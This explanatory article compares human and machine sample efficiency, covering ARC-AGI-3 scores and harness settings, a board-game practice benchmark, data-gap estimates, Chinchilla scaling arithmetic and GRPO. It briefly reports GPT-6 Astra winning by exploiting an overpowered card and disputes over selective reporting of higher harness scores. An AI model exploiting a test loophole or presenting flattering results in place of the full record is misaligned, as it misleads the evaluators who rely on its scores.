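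An imagined game contains no new information about the world. Everything in the model came from the two hours of real play, so the program has extracted more from the same evidence. People also go over past events in their heads, and nobody counts that towards their hours of practice. Imagined play is also cheap. Ye and colleagues trained a network for one game in about seven hours on four graphics processors, which would cost about $84 at $3 an hour for each processor.

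The reply is enough where only real experience is scarce, as in robotics. But anyone who cites the Atari scores as evidence that networks now learn the way people do has to answer Byrnes's objection, because the program does an enormous amount of computation for each real decision. The method also needs a world that the program can model from a couple of hours of data. Atari games are unusually easy to model because they have one screen, one score and fairly regular motion.

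### A game without instructions

Unlike a neural network with random weights, a person starting a new video game already knows that objects persist, that walls block the way and that games usually have a goal. A pretrained language model also has such knowledge, so a game tests it properly only if the game is new.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of reasoning, designed a set of such games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). They are turn-based puzzles on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colors. The player has up to five keys, an undo key and the option of selecting a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both how the game works and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and acts as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

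The designers tried to keep out anything a model could have memorized. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and rely only on basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents with intentions. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined. They also ran up to a million random actions on each game to confirm that levels after the tutorial could not be won by luck.

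The score depends on how many actions a model takes on each level compared with a human baseline. Only moves that change the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. To get a full score, it must finish every level of every game with no more actions than the baseline.

### What the tested people actually did

The baseline comes from 458 members of the public. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 90-minute sessions at a test center in San Francisco, in which each person got one attempt at each game. ARC Prize first set the baseline for each level at the number of actions the second-best player took. In April 2026 it switched to the median player, because a lucky early choice could give the best players an action count that nobody could match by reasoning. It also raised the maximum score for a very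 efficiently played level to 115 percent, so that one poor level would not necessarily ruin the score for an otherwise excellent game.

The foundation says people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. But its figures for the 25 published games add up to only 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another.

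The median also covers only the people who completed the level. A machine that scores 100 percent therefore does as well as the typical successful player on every level of every game, which few of the people tested could have done. But the foundation paid people a bonus for finishing, not for using fewer actions, so some may have taken more actions than they needed.

### From under 1 percent to 99.9 in six months

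When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.51 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also scored no higher than 1 percent. The foundation studied 160 of these two models' games and traced the low scores to repeated reasoning errors, as The Decoder reports in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games, which the foundation does not publish, and 13.3 percent on the public ones.

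OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts part of the blame on the official test software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also discarded the oldest part.

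OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and, instead of discarding history, used compaction, in which the model summarizes a long history and continues from the summary. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth as much output. That was about ten points below the average human tester's score, which OpenAI estimated at 48 percent from the published game records.

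Other researchers got further by having models write a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a system called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model identifies which parts of the grid to treat as objects, writes the game's rules as a program, and checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far. It then uses the program to plan its moves. The program serves the same purpose as MuZero's world model, but it is a few pages of code rather than a set of weights fitted over thousands of updates.

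Schema scored about 99 percent with two of Anthropic's models and 95 percent with Sol. When it scored below 80 percent on a game, the team ran that game again with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the better result. People in the foundation's study had only one attempt. Schema was also tested on the public games, which developers can study while they build their systems.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on semi-private games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent with the standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The score was 99.9 percent with a provider adapter, which keeps the hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

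| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard setup (thousands of dollars) | Cost, provider adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |

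More reasoning made the runs cheaper in almost every row, presumably because a model that understands the game wastes fewer turns. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even at the lowest effort setting, which suggests that a good record of what has happened so far matters at least as much as long deliberation.

### Fewer moves than people, at a higher price

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. It now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, because a leading model that understands the mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as people.

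Astra's notes give some idea of how it does this. It invented a shorthand for each game that recorded the positions of objects, the lengths of moving parts and the order of planned moves. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote small tools for individual games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added one for combat and one to predict where the patrols would go.

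People may learn such games in a similar way. In *The Neural Architecture of Theory-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues compared brain scans of people learning Atari-style games with a computer model that learns by forming a theory of the game's objects and rules. Activity in the prefrontal cortex reflected the content of the theory, and activity there and in visual areas reflected moments when the theory had to change. This match is only a correlation, and it does not show that Astra's notes work like anything in the brain. But it makes it less likely that people learn these games mainly by slowly adjusting habits, as the 2015 Atari network did.

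Astra was efficient in moves but expensive to run. The foundation built 135 games and published 25, so the semi-private set contains at most 110, which means the 99.9 percent run cost at least $171 a game. The foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. It also estimates that the electricity equivalent of a player's brain activity costs less than a tenth of a cent a game. People were much cheaper by either measure, though the electricity comparison overstates the gap because Astra's price also covers chips and staff.

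Byrnes's objection also applies here, because ARC-AGI-3 does not count internal reasoning. A model can test a plan internally many times before making a move. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but much more computation.

### The argument over memory

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 and gave only the higher score in that sentence. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web, attributed the result to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also raised some of Astra's other published scores after the announcement. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that companies can improve their results by rerunning tests under different conditions.

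Choosing the best of several runs explains little of Astra's score here, because all six results with the adapter are between 96.7 and 99.9 percent. The choice matters far more under the standard setup, where the results range from 17.5 to 62.7 percent.

The adapter alone can't explain the score either. Sol had much the same two features in July and scored only 38.3 percent on the public games. Under the unchanged standard setup, Sol scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games and Astra scored 62.7 percent. Astra, the newer model, is clearly better at these games, though how much of that ability shows in its score depends on the software.

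The right score depends on the comparison. The foundation keeps the standard setup to treat every company's model alike, and because it thinks a truly general system should be able to decide what to write down. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems fairer, because the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The foundation now publishes both scores.

Prior training is a harder problem. The foundation warns in its description of the test that a company could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, which would reduce the need to learn anything new during the test. It suspects that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, by design or by accident. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the right color names for the numbers in an ARC puzzle, although the prompt did not say which number stood for which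 color. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones, but they share a format that has been public since March. If Astra practised on thousands of such games beforehand, its few moves in a new one are only a small part of the experience behind its performance.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized AI companies' claims, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model builds symbolic world models, but asks how robust that ability is. He expects the model to perform best where answers can be checked and to have many problems in open-ended real tasks.

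### The December results

The foundation's results of December 4 show that more than one model has this ability. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon came close.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
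| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | July | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads under the standard setup. Gemini gains almost 48 points from its adapter and GPT-6.2 Astra gains about 30, so the standard setup partly measures how well a model performs after losing its earlier reasoning.

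Small systems have improved as well. The foundation also runs a competition in which programs must work without internet access on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56 percent, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard with an open model, running on one graphics processor for nine hours. Its agents try short series of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Nobody trained the weights on the test games, so everything the agents learned about each game was in their context and those files.

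### Does practice help?

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a player grasps a new game, but not whether the player improves over many attempts. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to measure that improvement with *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. The part used in the test takes an experienced person two to four hours to play through.

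Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that the models tested at the launch in July 2026 did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs, although they had the rulebook and could take notes. An expert human reached 20 objectives. Much of the gap between the expert and the models came from fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck is empty. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round, the two best models lost 2.1, and random play lost 3.5.

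The models also explored too little. They mostly kept to a few of the 32 basic types of deck, even though the choice could double the best possible score. A guide containing an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives to their results, so they had trouble carrying out good strategies as well as discovering them.

Epoch AI then tested people in nearly the same conditions, as described in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. The 15 participants had varied experience of the game, and 13 stayed in the study. Like the models, they could play ten times, and their final score was the better of their last two playthroughs. The best person completed all 21 objectives.

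GPT-6 Astra outscored the median person in September. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page on one of the benchmark's designers, the model got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned it because it let players avoid most of the planning that the test was meant to measure.

A high score still does not show that a model learned from practice, since it might have played just as well on the first day. To separate the two, Epoch AI calculates a learning score:

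learning score = best of two playthroughs after practice − best of two without practice

For a model, the second number comes from separate runs in which it gets only two playthroughs and is told that both count. If it completes 9 objectives in those runs and 14 after eight practice games, its learning score is 5. People can't forget the game and start again, so for them the second number is the better of their first two playthroughs. They knew that those early games would not count, which may have lowered their first scores and made their improvement look larger than it was.

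In July, the models' learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained 2 or 3. According to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs were Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2.

These models learn by writing better notes. A single playthrough is too long for the context that Epoch AI allows most of them, so they have to summarize their history several times per game, and they lose any detail that isn't in the summary or notes. An outside audit found that the models filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and seldom corrected contradictions in them. It suggested making the models reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because keeping useful notes is part of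 what it wants to measure, though it accepts that a better setup might reveal more learning.

### Beyond a single session

Every game in these tests has a fixed goal, even if the player has to discover it. ARC-AGI-3's games are also deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful experiment can be enough to establish a rule. The foundation says that its games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A person starting a business or a research project has to decide what is worth attempting, may wait months for the result, and cannot always tell whether a failure was bad luck.

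The tests are short as well. The foundation designed its games to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, and ten playthroughs of *Earthborne Rangers* take 20 to 40 hours. Epoch AI also tried 18 playthroughs, but stopped because the extra ones had little effect for their cost. Go professionals keep improving for years, and these experiments cannot show whether a model with a notebook would too, or would stop once it had written down the obvious lessons.

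A model also loses what it learned in a session when the session ends, unless someone saves its notes and gives them back. EfficientZero V2 keeps its skill in its weights, but it trains a new network for every Atari game, so nothing it learns in Breakout carries over to the next game. The people in the foundation's study played about nine games per session and could use what they noticed in earlier games to play later ones.

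## Why do people seem to need so much less data than networks?

GPT-6 Astra solved ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer moves than people, but it had first trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Estimates of the overall data gap between people and networks range from about a thousandfold to a millionfold. Researchers disagree about how much of the gap comes from what people already know when they start a task, from their senses, from the size of their brains, or from a better way of learning.

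### Two hundred million words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, this comes to 210 million words by age 18, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He estimates that leading language models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as many as 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as many. The "million fold" difference that Patel mentions would require 200 trillion. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the report on a contest in training language models on little text, gives a smaller gap. Children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, and large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

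Sample efficiency compares learners at the same level of skill, and none of these ratios quite does that. A model trained on trillions of tokens can write in dozens of human and programming languages, and part of its training data gave it knowledge that no single person has. Patel's comparison of total reading therefore overstates the gap for any one ability.

His examples of single skills avoid this problem. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience count as training. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, he adds, but late in training a language model may attempt each RL problem hundreds or thousands of times, and companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single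 professional skill.

### What a player already knows

A person who sees a ladder in a new video game expects to be able to climb it. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such expectations help. The researchers built a game in which players had to take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster, but didn't tell them the goal. They then changed the game's appearance to hide one kind of familiar cue at a time, keeping the layout and the shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

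| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognizable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading objects, such as deadly coins and ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
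| As in the fourth row, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

Hiding everything made people about 11 times slower and their movements almost random. The true effect is probably larger, because many people gave up on that version and the time limit was 30 minutes. General expectations, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating, helped more than specific ones, such as what a key is for. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key before the door, whereas nearly everyone did in the original.

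To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave similarly altered versions of a smaller game to an RL program that started with no knowledge. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the program. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network is built to treat similar patterns the same way. The full-size game was too hard for the program, so this control is only approximate.

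The smaller game also gives a rough idea of how much of the gap prior knowledge explains. People finished the ordinary version in about 3,000 actions, while the program took about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. With unfamiliar textures, people took about 6,500 actions and the program still took about 4 million, which reduced the ratio to about 600. If hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold in this game too, the program would still need about 120 times as many actions as people.

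People in the experiment still knew that games have goals, that things fall, and that the left arrow key moves a character left. Rotating the game by 90 degrees or reversing the controls raised the average time to about three minutes. The remaining factor of 120 could therefore come from other prior knowledge, a better learning method or both.

Pretraining gives a language model prior knowledge too, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this knowledge can make learning a new game very fast. Patel replies that it doesn't explain why models need so many examples of each new professional skill after pretraining. Prior knowledge also doesn't explain why a network needs trillions of tokens to acquire it, while a child needs a few years.

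### What evolution could have supplied

Patel considers the objection that evolution was a form of pretraining, so that a child starts with the results of billions of years of experience. He answers that the genome is too small to hold them. It has about 3 billion letters, each of four possible kinds, so it can store at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which allows a byte for each letter.) Only 1 to 2 percent of the genome codes for proteins. A model with 5 trillion weights, his rough figure for the largest current ones, takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes a weight, about 13,000 times as much as the genome can store.

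The mismatch is even greater for the brain. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, which leaves 0.00006 bits of genome for each. The genome therefore cannot specify each synapse individually, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience.

A small genome could still make learning much faster by specifying how to learn. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the measures of error that learning is meant to reduce. He credits Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, with the view that the loss functions mattered more.

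Some evidence from machines supports this idea. A standard RL algorithm did not come close to solving Dubey and colleagues' smaller game in 10 million steps. The program that solved it in 4 million had an added curiosity reward, which encourages exploration even when the game gives no points. Such a reward takes only a few lines of code and would easily fit in a genome. KataGo's extra training targets, which cut its training time by more than a third, also take little code to specify. Nobody has shown that rewards and targets like these can together improve efficiency by a factor of thousands, and developers would have to rediscover the ones that evolution found.

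### Does seeing count as data?

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, and none of this is in the count of 200 million words. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. The two eyes see much the same scene, so together they might provide 1.2 times as much information as one. Over the roughly 200 million seconds that a child is awake by the age of 12, this comes to

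1.2 × 10^7 × 2 × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

or 300 terabytes. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, stored at two bytes a token, is 80 terabytes. By this measure a 12-year-old has received about four times as much data as a large language model.

Patel estimates a person's full sensory input up to adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The estimate from the retina, at two bytes a token, is 150 trillion tokens by the age of 12. The figures differ so much because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and there is no agreed way to count how much of the input is new. Depending on the counting method, a child could use thousands of times less data than a network, about as much, or anything in between. A fair count would also have to include the images and video that many language models now train on.

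Blind and deaf people provide a better test than any of these estimates. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99 percent of sensory data, yet people born blind are just as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need sight. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. If the quantity of sensory data explained human learning, losing nearly all of it should do great harm.

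The senses could still play a smaller role despite this counterexample. A blind child can pick things up, drop them and learn by sound and touch how other people respond. A few well-chosen experiments like these may teach more about cause and effect than years of passively watching video. Blind people's intelligence is therefore evidence against explanations based on the volume of sensory data, but not against those based on the ability to act.

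### How much data would a bigger model save?

Larger models generally learn more from each token. If a synapse does about the same job as a weight, the brain is 20 times as large as a model with 5 trillion weights, so size might explain why it needs less data. Researchers can estimate the effect of size from the best-known scaling law for language models.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

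L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra error from a limited number of weights, and the third is that from limited data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

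The team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights and used the same training compute. Researchers now call the formula the Chinchilla law.

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. With compute fixed, a model with 1 percent more weights has to train on about 1 percent fewer tokens. The extra weights reduce the second term by a percent of its value, and the missing tokens increase the third by b percent of its value. At the best division of compute, the two changes cancel out:

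a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The second term is therefore b/a times the third, and the total avoidable error is

L − E = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Now suppose that an infinitely large model reaches the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′. Its second term is zero, so L − E = B/D′^b. Setting the two expressions equal gives

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the data. Patel rounds the saving to a factor of 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. Dividing the 50,000-fold gap by 8.5 still leaves a gap of almost 6,000-fold.

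The brain is finite, so its size would save even less data than an infinitely large model would. Under the same formula, a model 20 times as large as the compute-optimal one would need about 4.5 times less data.

The result depends little on the choice of published constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a graph and found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, give a saving of 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) set the two exponents equal and got 0.3527, which also gives 7.1.

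The saving is larger for a model that is too small for its data. Developers often train small models on extra text because small models take less compute to run. For a model trained on 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens for its size, the original constants give a saving of a factor of about 140. Patel's comparison uses 100 trillion tokens for 5 trillion weights, or 20 tokens per weight, which is close to what Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, so its model is not too small for its data.

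### Far outside the fitted range

An infinitely large model is a long way from the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and so is the brain. Two hundred million words for 100 trillion synapses is 0.000002 words per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly only for five models, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, and left them out of their main fit. The brain's ratio is about 200,000 times lower than 0.4.

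The law also predicts less accurately at larger scales than its good fit suggests. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted it to the lower-compute runs in the original data and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions were noticeably worse than the fit, and they worsened as the gap in compute grew.

One likely fault is that the law adds the effects of size and data separately. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found errors of several percent for models with very little or very much data for their size. Increasing size and data together reduced the loss by more than a simple sum allows. They proposed a formula with one more constant, k:

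L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

When they used smaller runs from their own experiments to predict three much larger ones, the average error fell from 5.2 percent with the Chinchilla law to 0.7 percent.

This change does not strengthen the argument from brain size. The saving is still (1 + b/a)^(1/b), with refitted constants, because two models have equal loss when their sums inside the brackets are equal. The measured interaction between size and data implies that k is less than 1. If k were 0.5, a and b would have to double for the loss to fall at the same rate as before, and the saving would shrink from a factor of 8.5 to a factor of 2.9.

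In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw the same kind of interaction when they trained models repeatedly on 100 million to 400 million tokens. Less data hurt large models more than small ones, whereas the Chinchilla law predicts the same penalty for every size. A large model trained on little data therefore benefits less from its size than the law implies.

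Hoffmann and colleagues designed the law to divide a compute budget between weights and tokens, and it has a better record at that. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best number of tokens per weight hardly changes with the budget because a and b are nearly equal. But this doesn't test what happens with a ten-millionth as many tokens per weight.

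The figure of 8.5 is therefore unreliable, but size could explain the whole gap only if the true saving were 50,000-fold. With equal exponents, that requires b to be about 0.064, less than a quarter of any fitted value. The known errors also suggest that the true saving is smaller than 8.5-fold. These estimates apply to current network designs and training methods, and a synapse may do more than a weight. If the brain learns by other rules, the law does not apply to it.

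### A better algorithm?

Byrnes believes that the brain's learning algorithm is much more sample-efficient than any existing neural network algorithm. He also guesses that, with the right algorithm, a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. He bases that guess mainly on his estimates of how much computation the brain does, and only partly on how much less data people need.

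Byrnes's argument about driving allows for a teenager's prior experience. A program could first spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then take 30 hours of driving lessons in a real car. Byrnes thinks that if any known algorithm could learn to drive this way, someone would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

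The inference is weaker than it looks, because companies have had other reasons to choose their current approach. A car's computer can run only a fairly small network, and small networks need more data. Simulated driving is also cheap. Even if an algorithm that learned like a teenager already existed, it might need a much larger computer than a car can carry. Byrnes, however, does not think size or cost is the obstacle.

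Running his thought experiment would provide better evidence than arguing about it. Researchers could give a very large network, trained with known methods, roughly the experience of a childhood and then 30 hours of driving lessons. If it learned to drive safely, no major algorithm would be missing. If it failed even with the size, curiosity rewards and imagined practice that current methods allow, Byrnes's case would be much stronger.

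A method that greatly reduced both data and computation would be another sign of a missing algorithm. EfficientZero and similar programs need little real play, but they do far more computation for each decision they learn from. Known techniques could be combined differently to trade computation for data in this way, but training a human-level system on one graphics card would require more than a new combination of them.

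Patel sees little sign that training itself has become more sample-efficient in recent years. He attributes most recent progress to more and better data, which he argues is why the makers of open models catch up within months. They can train on a leading model's answers but cannot copy its developer's unpublished training methods. This argument is suggestive at best, since methods also spread when researchers publish many of them or change employers. *AI Learning Efficiency* goes further and calls the approach behind language models fundamentally incompatible with learning language from only millions of tokens. On this view, a program that learned from so little would have to start from a pretrained model or use different techniques.

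### When waste is affordable

Patel's point that a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions depends on how often customers use each skill. Suppose the examples and practice tasks for one skill cost $10 million. If customers use the skill a billion times, the data cost one cent per use. If they use it a thousand times, the data cost $10,000 per use, and hiring a person is probably cheaper.

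The disagreement is about how much valuable work falls into the second group. Patel expects AI companies to earn a great deal from common office tasks, which they can add to the training data in advance. He thinks other jobs, including software engineering, involve unfamiliar problems every day. In June 2026 he said he would bet that overall demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than it was then.

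Models can also learn some of what they need during a task, as they did in ARC-AGI-3, without further training. The more they can learn from a manual or a few examples, the less a company has to prepare. This works best when the relevant information fits in the model's context and feedback is quick.

According to Patel, the AI companies plan to handle the harder jobs by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. This depends on whether models can learn to do AI research despite their poor sample efficiency. Computer experiments are easy to repeat and often give a clear score, which favors the plan. But if progress depends on a few large training runs or on an idea unlike anything in the training data, poor sample efficiency would hold back the research meant to fix it.

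### Training on a lifetime of words

Developers have a more immediate reason to care about data. Text on the web grows by about 3 percent a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold, according to figures that Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They asked how well a model could do with unlimited compute but only 200 million training tokens, which is Patel's estimate of what a person takes in by adulthood.

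The simplest approach is to train on the same text several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that up to four passes are almost as useful as new text, after which the benefit falls quickly. Kim and colleagues found that with too many passes or too many weights, a model starts to memorize its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Their model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

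Weight decay fixed this by pulling every weight slightly toward zero during training, which makes memorizing harder. The best setting was up to 30 times stronger than usual. With it, larger models always did better, and the loss approached an estimated limit of 3.43 as the number of weights grew.

An ensemble did better still. Kim and colleagues trained several networks on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averaged their predictions. Three networks of 300 million weights each beat the estimated limit for a single network of any size. One explanation is that a passage often contains several clues to the next word, and a single network tends to rely on one of them, while separately trained networks rely on different ones.

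The team estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the limit of what larger networks and larger ensembles could achieve together. A single network trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of its size. In a test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion, which the team counts as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

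Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest in training on 100 million tokens with no limit on compute. In March 2026, an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight, a billion tokens would suit a model with 50 million weights, so the ensemble was about 360 times as large. Xu and colleagues found that hiding random words in the input during part of the training helped about as much as having 1.3 times the data, even when the model already used strong weight decay.

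Training on small datasets also allows a more direct comparison with people than a ratio of word counts does. Xu and colleagues' best model had 1.4 billion weights and trained on 100 million different tokens, roughly the number a nine-year-old would have encountered at Patel's rate. It correctly answered 39 percent of a set of easy school science questions and chose the most sensible continuation of a passage 29 percent of the time. Guessing would give 25 percent on both tests. A nine-year-old would presumably do much better, so a large gap remains when the number of words is the same, though the child has also had nine years of seeing and doing things.

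*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* treats three methods as competing uses for spare compute once text runs out: regularization (measures against memorizing, such as weight decay), ensembles, and pre-pretraining (training on other data before ordinary language). Even a tenfold saving in data would only reduce a 50,000-fold gap to 5,000-fold. Ensembles, repeated passes and hidden words all save data by doing more computation on each word, so they do not yet provide the saving in both data and compute that Byrnes expects from a better algorithm.

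## Does reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks scale as predictably as on games?

Since late 2024, AI companies have improved language models at mathematics and programming largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Performance rises with compute along a regular curve, as it does in games, but researchers have tested their predictions over a much smaller range. The curve also flattens long before the models solve every problem.

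### Eight attempts at one problem

Many developers start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Suppose a problem asks for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5. The model writes eight solutions, choosing each token with some randomness so that the solutions differ. Two of them reach the correct answer, 1, and get a reward of 1. The other six get 0. GRPO then gives each solution an advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the group:

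advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct solution therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make every token in the two correct solutions more likely and every token in the six wrong ones less likely.

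GRPO also limits how far one batch of solutions can push a token's probability, usually to 20 percent above or below its starting value. If a token starts at 0.50, the push stops once the probability reaches 0.60 for a correct solution or 0.40 for a wrong one.

The size of the push depends on how many of the eight solutions are correct:

| Correct solutions | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
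|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

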